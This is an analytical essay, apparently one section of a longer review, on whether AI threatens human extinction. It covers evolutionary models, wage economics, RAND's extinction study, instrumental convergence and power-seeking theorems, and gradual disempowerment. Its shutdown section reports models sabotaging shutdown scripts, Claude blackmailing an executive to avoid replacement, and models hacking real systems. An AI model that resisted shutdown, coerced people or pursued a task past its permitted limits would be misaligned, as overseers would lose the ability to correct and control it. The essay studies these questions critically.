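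Bacteria multiply within hours and animals cannot live without them, advantages that people would lack. Machines on Earth would also compete with people for land, energy and metals. Having different needs would not guarantee people's safety either, because a machine that doesn't breathe loses nothing if the air becomes unbreathable. By draining marshes and clearing forests for other purposes, humans have eliminated many species that never competed with them for food.

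People and machines might also merge, as the biologist Paul Rainey discusses in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). Ancient microbes joined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, and neither partner displaced the other. Rainey suggests that AI systems that reproduce could form a similar partnership with people, or that each generation of humans could inherit AI as part of its development, much as it now inherits language. The combination of human and AI would then reproduce and evolve as a unit.

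Rainey cites transmissible cancer as a precedent for hostile AI. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumor cells have escaped the body that produced them and become separate lineages that evolve and spread from animal to animal. These lineages came from the species they now exploit, much as AI came from humans. The dog cancer has lasted for thousands of years without wiping out dogs, which fits Boudry's point that parasites rarely destroy their hosts.

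If humans merged with machines, they would avoid extinction but might still lose control. Rainey notes that when independent organisms combine into a larger one, the parts give up much of their autonomy. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from ancient microbes that lived independently, but they can no longer live on their own.

### What happened to horses

Working horses are the best-known example of workers replaced by machines, but for centuries new technology did not reduce demand for them. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how a horse could pull 50 times as much along a canal as on a road. People still used about as many horses, because cheaper transport meant more goods to move. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But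 people and goods still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Then engines became good enough to do almost everything a horse did. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, according to a passage reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States was 85% below its peak. The change was slow enough to mislead observers. Early tractors could plow but not work between rows of growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

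The replacement of horses by machines is a warning against assuming that people will always find new work because they always have. It is weak evidence for human extinction, since horses still exist and people keep them for racing and riding. Their numbers fell mainly because owners stopped breeding them. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms.

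Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, and they own things. Horses that tractors put out of work had no savings or investments to live on, and they could not vote.

### Comparative advantage

Economists who reject the comparison with horses often appeal to comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less output elsewhere by doing it than someone else would. Since a machine cannot do everything at once, total output is higher when some tasks are left to people, even if the machine is better at all of them.

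*Learning more from horse employment history* tests this argument with the example of a farm. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and that a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with three acres to plow can plow one with the horse and use the tractor time saved to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling them earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

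Comparative advantage therefore ensures that there is something useful for people to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. Matthew Barnett makes this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He considers machines that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work, and starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

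Here *L* is labor (human and machine together), *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ.

With exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by about 94% if machines multiply the labor supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by only half, and doubling the technology term *A* would make up for that. Wages then depend on whether technology improves fast enough to compensate for the shortage of land.

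Barnett thinks that technological progress might keep human wages up for many years but not forever. Even 1% growth in productivity a year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. Once progress slows, adding machines makes land and energy scarcer and labor less valuable. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of feeding a worker, because workers starved and labor became scarce again. That limit would no longer hold if machines needed less energy than people do. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

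In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replies that Barnett's formula treats machines and people as perfect substitutes, which would require one AI to be worth the same number of people in every task. If it is worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people and machines can specialize, and adding more machines makes each person more productive. Horses got no such benefit because engines were better than them by about the same factor at everything. People can also use whatever the machines invent, whereas a horse could not drive a tractor. Finally, people own the machines and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

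Tabarrok's point about substitution is sound, but he admits it does not settle what happens to wages. People might produce more while the price of what they produce falls even faster. He also describes a bad case in which expensive robots of roughly human intelligence replace many workers but do little to speed up technology. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses but later ones were good substitutes, which is another reason for caution.

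Even if Barnett is right, people would not necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. Children and many pensioners already live without wages, and Barnett expects people could live well on dividends, government support or charity. Falling wages would lead to extinction only if people also lost these other means of support, which depends on who holds power.

The Scientific American essay on evolution describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute anything to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger. It may conquer the first country, and it may eventually dispense with its own people.

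Whether competition with machines would end in human extinction depends largely on how much it costs to support people. Suppose that a country's economy would grow 10% a year if it reinvested everything, but that it spends 0.1% of what it would have reinvested on its people. Its growth would fall to 9.99%, and after a thousand years an otherwise identical rival that spent nothing on people would be only about 10% larger. At that cost, competition gives machines little reason to abandon people, though a country that didn't value people might still want their land.

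### Whether helping people would pay

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo, a financial economist, and Chaoyi Zhao, both at MIT, examine this hope with a mathematical model and find that dependence alone does not ensure kind treatment. In their model, if one family of AI systems makes humanity richer or healthier, rival families benefit too, but only the helpful family bears the burden of helping. Helpful behavior spreads only if people favor the particular systems that have helped them.

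In the model, people do this by deciding which systems to restore after a breakdown:

1. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy in an AI family either helps people, which uses up a fraction *c* of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies.
2. With probability *p*, a shock such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown hits the whole family at once.
3. People restore some of the copies. If their targeting is perfect, they restore all those that helped and none of the others.
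4. The family whose numbers grow fastest over many cycles comes to dominate.

Helping works like insurance. A family that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but if it cannot repair itself, the first shock destroys it. Let *f* be the share of copies that help. In a normal cycle, the family's growth is proportional to 1 − *cf*. After a shock, the number of survivors is proportional to *f*. The long-run growth rate is therefore a constant plus:

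*p* × ln *f* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *cf*)

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or when *f* = 1 if *p*/*c* is greater than 1. If the probability of a shock is 0.02 and the loss from helping is 0.05, *f* is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so selection favors systems that help people 40% of the time. Selection doesn't favor helping more often, because helping insures systems against shocks, which are rare, but they bear the loss from helping in every cycle.

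Machines that can repair themselves need less insurance. If *h* is their own capacity for repair as a fraction of the human capacity, the best share becomes:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

Selection favors no help at all once the machines' own capacity for repair reaches about 41% of the human capacity (*h* = 0.02/(0.98 × 0.05)). Machines would then gain nothing by helping people, even though people could still be much better at repair.

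Helping is also less worthwhile when people make mistakes. Suppose that the machines cannot repair themselves, and that people restore 90% of the machines that help but also 10% of those that don't. The best share then falls from 40% to 28%. If people are right less than about 78% of the time, the best share is zero.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways an arrangement that starts well could break down. Machines might put resources into repairing themselves, and once this protects them better than spending the same resources on helping people, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-repair. The AI population might outgrow people's capacity to repair it, so that each copy can expect less repair. People might also stop checking which systems deserve restoring, because checking takes effort and those who don't check get the same benefits.

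Some helpfulness may also be too little for people to survive. In the model, helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population, other activity lowers it, and both effects become stronger as machines become more numerous relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if:

*f* > harm / (benefit + harm)

Suppose the machines' capacity for repair is 10% of the human capacity. The best share of machine activity to spend helping people is then about 30%. Whether people survive at that share depends on how much good the helpful activity does compared with the harm from an equal amount of other activity. If the good equals the harm, people need a share above 50%, so they die out even though the machines help them 30% of the time. If the good is three times the harm, people need only 25%, and both populations grow. This result applies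 when the machines can outgrow people without any human repairs.

In the model, machines that cannot repair themselves at all are much less dangerous, because they can't drive the human population to zero. They may cause it to shrink, but then fewer people are left to restore the machines, so each shock does the machines more damage. As the number of machines falls, the human population recovers.

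Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which a larger human population can do more repairs, so human growth and machine helpfulness reinforce each other. In 1,000 runs that differed only in the timing of shocks, people secured their future within ten human generations 52% of the time. In one pair of runs, five early shocks slowed the machines enough for people to succeed, but a single early shock did not.

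These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the quantities behind them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the 40% even depends on how long a cycle lasts. Developers also try to train AI to be helpful directly, without waiting for selection. Lo and Zhao expect the effect of human control to fade once people no longer decide which systems get copied, unless helping still gives those systems an advantage. The more robust result is that machines' dependence on people protects people in two ways. It can reward machines for helping, and it stops them from outlasting the people who maintain them. Both protections weaken as machines learn to maintain themselves.

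### How AI might kill everyone

In a study published in May 2025, a small RAND team led by the scientist Michael Vermeer looked for a way AI could kill every human being. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

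They examined three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, they could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Engineered disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to rebuild the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%. The hard part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not tell how likely this scenario was, but could not rule it out.
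- **Heating the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The industrial gas scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report calling it "a true extinction threat", though the team was unsure what part AI would play in it. According to the report, an attacker could also combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic.

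According to the team, to cause human extinction an AI would have to aim at it, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. They also still depend on people, so they lack the fourth item on RAND's list, the ability to operate without humans. Gaining that ability would also remove the protection in Lo and Zhao's model.

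RAND used a demanding standard for extinction, under which the AI would fail if a single community survived. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also includes events that kill *almost* all humans. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a more intelligent opponent need not limit itself to three methods that people have thought of. It also argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had taken control could then take its time and use any method to cause extinction.

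The first objection is fair, but it can't show that a fourth method exists. The second is more important, because it separates the difficulty of killing everyone from the difficulty of ruling them. The Dutch example supports only part of it. The Netherlands surrendered quickly, but the occupation lasted five years. It ended because outside armies defeated the occupier, and there would be none after a worldwide takeover.

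RAND's finding that extinction requires intent also depends on people still having the power to stop it. The team reasoned that nobody could release so much gas by accident, because the project would have to be hidden from people who would otherwise stop it. If people had already lost that power, the project would not need to be hidden, and machines might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of their industry, just as people have destroyed the habitats of other species without wanting them to die out. The study makes a quick, deliberate extermination look very hard, but it is much less informative about a slow decline from competition, as in the Lotka-Volterra model.

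### Whether succession would be a catastrophe

Some people expect machines to replace humanity and do not mind. Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought of them as descendants, to whom people would hand over the world as parents do. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, takes a similar view in the 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He considers succession inevitable, for four reasons:

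1. No government or organization gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The fourth reason is a form of the displacement premise, and Sutton defends it only by calling it inevitable. He also allows that the successors might be humans with enhanced abilities, in which case humanity would not have lost a competition with machines.

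Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming the change. Building new minds would be a triumph of people's efforts, over thousands of years, to understand their own. He sees the change as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Designed minds could understand and redesign themselves, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard these minds as our offspring or as strangers. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that he also thinks it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

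Patel accepts all four steps but does not find the conclusion comforting. He points out that Nazis were human, yet we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. So kinship with our successors doesn't make it safe to hand them power. That depends on what they value and what they would do to the people still alive. Sutton replies that most people have never had much control over the world, that humanity's record is poor, and that we should not feel entitled to have things our way just because we were here first.

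A more basic objection is that people need no cosmic justification for wanting to survive. *Alignment and succession* holds that you may protect yourself and your descendants simply because they are yours, and have goals "without justifying them in 'objective' language". In a comment on the essay, a defender of succession answers that someone might come to love an AI and prefer it to a biological child. That would be a reason to let people choose such heirs for themselves, but not to let anyone choose for everyone else.

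*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* tries to argue against succession without favoring our own species. It argues that evolution made humans into creatures that improve themselves, whereas people designed AI. This contrast is weak because AI might improve itself faster than people do. A better impartial objection is that the successors might not have experiences. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine can have no mental life, no one in a world of only machines could enjoy it.

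Sutton considers the replacement of humanity certain but disputes how bad it would be, so his view does not make the risk negligible. His own conditions also exclude most of the outcomes that people fear. He tells Patel that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". People who starved because machines had outbid them for land, or who died in an engineered pandemic, would not have agreed to be replaced.

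## Dangers that need neither premise

Someone who is sure that machines will never compete with people for survival has ruled out one way AI could destroy humanity's future. To call the whole risk negligible on that basis, they also need the dependence claim, that AI threatens humanity's existence only if the computing-power premise and the displacement premise are both true. A single plausible route to catastrophe that doesn't require both premises would refute this claim, and there are at least four candidates.

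| Route | Computing-power premise | Displacement premise | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI seeks power | Needs very capable machines, however people come to build them | Not used | Planning: power helps with most goals |
| Gradual disempowerment | Needs machines that can do most valuable work | Not used in its evolutionary form | Institutions that no longer need people |
| Deliberate misuse | Not used | Not used | People who want to do great harm or rule forever |
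| Evolving AI below human level | Not used | Used in a weaker form | Fast, uncontrolled copying |

### Instrumental convergence

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned an AI conference about chess-playing robots. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a sufficiently powerful one would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. His reasoning does not involve evolution:

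1. The robot picks the actions that it predicts will win the most games of chess.
2. It wins no games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
3. It would win fewer games if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
4. More computers, energy and money would help it win, and its goal does not count harm to others as a cost.
5. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons.

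In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and defines them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". So he does not think they are inevitable, although he expects a clever system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

Whether a system gains by resisting shutdown depends on how likely shutdown is and on the drawbacks of resisting. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing. It finishes 90% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.9. It will therefore disable the switch unless the drawbacks of trying, such as the risk that the attempt fails, outweigh the gain of 0.18. If the task is so short that the chance of interruption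 is only 1%, the gain falls to 0.009, and a very small drawback is enough to deter it.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating digits of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The aims he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

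Bostrom attaches more conditions to the second thesis than most people who cite it. An agent might change its own goals to become a partner others can trust. It might not try to become more intelligent if it can get good advice. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort if the agent has no easy way to do it or faces rivals of similar power. His most alarming conclusion, that an AI would gather resources without limit, concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals and the technology to spread through space easily. Such a system might keep expanding even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, because it could always use more resources to check that it had counted correctly. A system about as capable as a person has much weaker reasons to behave this way.

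He also explains why good behavior might be poor evidence of safety. A system that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal will stop cooperating when something else serves the goal better.

### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent moving through a network of states, each with a reward. They define a state's power as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

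A small case contains the main idea. Suppose that an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to a single final state, or stay on and then choose among *n* other final states. Give each final state a random reward from the same distribution. Each of the *n* + 1 states is equally likely to be the best, so:

P(staying on is optimal) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

With three other states the probability is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%. The result does not really depend on randomness. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for any one of the *n* other states produces a reward function that favors staying on. So among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards, those that favor staying on outnumber the rest by *n* to 1. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this kind of result to agents that do not choose perfectly.

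The theorems count possible goals, but developers do not choose an AI's goal at random. A goal they have trained into a system might be one of the few that favor shutdown. The main results also do not generally cover environments that involve chance or reversible actions, as most real ones do. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems of this kind.

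### Whether usefulness leads to pursuit

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful for an AI to have from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them, which Bostrom conflates. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, a philosopher, achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to start a research program or hoard computer chips, since doing so would only delay the milk.

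Gallow then grants Bostrom a good deal. He assumes that a superintelligence has desires, and that they are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. If it makes one choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions he finds three biases:

- It leans toward actions that leave less to chance.
- It leans toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected.
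- It leans toward actions that allow more choices later.

The third bias has the same source as Turner's result. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of 99 others, today's is the best only once in a hundred times, so the agent will probably wait. But Gallow shows that a bias toward having more choices doesn't always favor staying alive. In his example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. This example is unusual, though. In ordinary work, a machine has no choices left once someone shuts it down, so the bias would normally favor staying on.

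Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false" and gives only weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default. A bias toward an action also does not make that action likely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion favor round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick exactly 500 million.

His assumption of random desires matters a great deal, and he makes it only for the sake of argument. Developers train AI to finish long tasks, and most long tasks require a system to keep running and to have access to tools and money. Bostrom's list is therefore more relevant to trained systems than to systems with random desires. But training also makes a system far more likely to want roughly what people want.

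Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler attack the item on the list that Gallow found most plausible. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals:

1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has.
2. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it.
3. So abandoning a goal does not make the agent fail to pursue any goal it has.

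This may be correct about what the word "rational" requires, but it is less reassuring as a prediction. A system decides whether to accept a change to its goal while it still has the old one. If it chooses actions by their expected effect on the old goal, it will prefer to block the change, whether or not accepting it would be irrational.

Thorstad (2026) makes the most general objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and he finds that none of the leading defenses establishes one. Power is fairly obviously useful for many goals, but it is much less obvious that AI systems would probably pursue so much of it that people permanently lost control.

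Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, questions whether AI would be consistent enough for the argument to apply. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she places systems on a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Useful systems could fall well short of that extreme. A house-tidying robot might consist of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", with nothing to push it to find strange new ways of tidying a house.

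Omohundro expected movement along the spectrum because a system that can improve itself would have reason to remove flaws such as circular preferences, which waste resources. An agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will keep going around in circles. Grace replies that a muddled system might also be muddled about how to fix itself, and could swap one inconsistency for another. She adds that customers dislike unpredictable side effects, so companies have some incentive to avoid extreme maximizers. She acknowledges that this incentive is incomplete, because some of the harm falls on people who are not customers.

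These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that a capable AI will almost certainly try to take over, but they show only that the risk is unproven, not that it is negligible. Gallow thinks the thesis contains some truth that may be a reason to worry, and that finding out whether it is requires empirical work on what future systems will want.

### Whether AI systems want anything

In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry argues that instrumental convergence relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the thesis as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry answers that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate, even though this would stop it from winning. In a later essay, he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting, non-negotiable and tied to a sense of self, from those of computers,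 which are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context.

Boudry is right about chess programs, because they search only through moves on the board, and pulling the plug is not one of them. Omohundro's robot, however, was supposed to plan over the real world, which includes the plug. An AI agent that can read and edit files on the computer it runs on is closer to Omohundro's robot in this respect, even if it has no sense of self.

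Boudry suggests that developers should always give AI conditional goals, such as doing a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. They could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the AI's reward to zero. This is sensible advice, but developers cannot write such a rule directly into a neural network. They have to train the behavior and check whether it holds in situations the training did not include. A penalty for resistance also works only if somebody notices the resistance.

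Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, goes further in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He writes that AIs "don't 'want' anything at all", and that a superintelligent one would wait for input, as its designers intended. If it did something else, he says, that would be a bug. That may be the right word, but a bug can do serious damage in a system that wants nothing, as when software bugs have destroyed rockets.

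Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI may become extremely capable but doubts that it must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own." Capable AI might instead consist of the short-lived, specialized models that Drexler describes. Krier was criticizing Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents a scenario for slowing AI development.

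The group answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that engineers inside the leading laboratories routinely talk about the motivations of AI systems because this helps predict what the systems will do. It added that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry objects that this misses the point, because he thinks Krier used "unitary" to mean that each system has a coherent set of drives, however many systems there are.

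Boudry's reading of Krier seems right, but the group's first answer still holds. If describing a system as having goals is the best way to predict what it will do, the description is useful whether or not the goals are real in some deeper sense.

A system that pursues a goal only until it finishes a job can still do great harm if the job is big enough. One reader replied to Boudry that a chatbot has no goals but an agent working through a long task does, and that the length of the tasks agents can manage is doubling about every seven months. Krier's alternative would make such harm less likely, but only if companies choose to build AI that way, and they now compete to sell agents that work longer with less supervision.

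### Shutdown tests and real break-ins

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. The models could edit the shutdown script, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. In later experiments with more models and prompts, the highest sabotage rate was 97%.

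Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation, which was that the models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When they made it clear that the shutdown order took priority, the models they tested obeyed every time. Palisade later found that a few models still interfered under clearer instructions, and that models resisted more when told they would never run again.

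Much of this behavior comes from trying to finish the task, as instrumental convergence would predict. But a model that obeys as soon as someone clarifies the order protects its goal only weakly. The effect of the "never run again" warning could come from a weak tendency toward self-preservation, or from imitating the many stories in which machines fear shutdown. The rates also vary so much with the wording that none is a good estimate of how often models would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

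A similar dispute concerns a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which Claude managed email at a fictional company. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did this in 96% of runs. Boudry finds the setup ludicrous, with every detail pointing toward blackmail, and agrees with Krier that models in such tests are playing a role. One of Anthropic's results fits poorly with the simplest form of this explanation. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Boudry concedes that role-play with the same effects as deception is a good reason not to give agents free access to email and bank accounts.

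The break-ins of summer 2026 involved real systems. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had told the model that broke into Hugging Face to attempt advanced attacks. The model was looking for material that would help it cheat on the test, and it then finished the task and reported its results. He takes this as proof that the model had no goals of its own. But the model did roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, which is that an AI will take things it has no right to because they help with the goal it was given. The thesis does not predict that an AI will invent new goals.

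Anthropic examined four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which exclude a separate one reported by British government testers.

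The models had orders to hack something, so the hacking is no evidence of a drive for power. Their important failure was carrying on despite signs that the targets were real. This supports the worry that a capable system will pursue a task past the limits its users would want, but not the idea that today's models are trying to survive, gather resources for later or hide their intentions. Four incidents, assessed by the company that made the models, cannot rule out that other models, or more capable ones, would do these things.

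### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which no machine ever seizes power. In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without people's work, spending and cooperation.
2. AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
3. Companies and countries that refuse to make the switch fall behind those that do.
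4. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to correct them.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on weakening the laws that protect citizens.
6. So people could permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

The argument requires that machines can do most valuable work, which is close to what the computing-power premise implies. The machines need not breed, evolve or want anything, and each could do exactly what its owner asks. Boudry and Friederich's evidence that people have domesticated AI therefore does not rebut the argument, since an obedient machine is a better substitute for an employee than a disobedient one.

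Countries that live off oil are the nearest precedent. A government funded by oil rather than by taxes on wages can ignore its citizens, and many such governments do. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests good institutions can outlast the economic need for them, at least for half a century and in a country that still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

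A sceptic can reasonably ask why voters would let the process run to the end, since it would be slow and visible, and people would start with the votes, the property and the law on their side. Kulveit and colleagues rely on competition to explain why nobody stops it. Competition could plausibly prevent one company or country from stopping alone, but it is less likely to prevent a large majority that has seen what is happening from acting together. The claim that the loss would be permanent has more support than it may seem to, because past rulers fell when soldiers refused to shoot, workers went on strike or officials changed sides, and a ruler with machines in all these jobs would not have to fear any of that.

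### People who use AI to do harm

Misuse requires less of AI than the other dangers do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, reckless competition, accidents within organizations, and rogue AI. Only the last is mainly about controlling machines more intelligent than people.

The clearest example of such a danger is a system for designing medicines. In 2022 researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The system could not hold a conversation, let alone match a person's general ability. Chemical weapons could not end humanity, but an engineered disease might come closer, because it spreads by itself.

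Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI to increase that number greatly. If one in a million such people tried to start a deadly pandemic in a given year, 30,000 people would make about one attempt every 33 years, while three million would make about three a year.

But knowing how to make a weapon is only part of the work. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world and had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Most people who had help from AI would probably fail too. To cause extinction, even a successful attack would have to reach isolated communities, and the RAND team found that reaching them would be the hard part.

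Kaplan replies that this danger exists without AI and that the same systems could develop vaccines, perhaps even a universal one. That could well reduce the overall risk in the long run, but in the short run an attacker has the advantage, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed as well as designed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its discovery.

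Misuse could also bring about an existential catastrophe that kills nobody. A government might use AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda so effective that no opposition could ever form. For this, AI would only have to read messages, recognize faces and flag suspicious behavior, which it already does without matching people at everything. Making such a regime both worldwide and permanent would be much harder, and no government has come close to doing so.

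Competition between armies can also lead to accidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. An army that automates such decisions to act faster may remove the person who would have refused.

Kaplan writes that if somebody orders an advanced AI to wipe out humanity, "that's on us". Like the argument from human frailty, this establishes who is to blame but not how large the risk is.

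### What remains of the case for negligible risk

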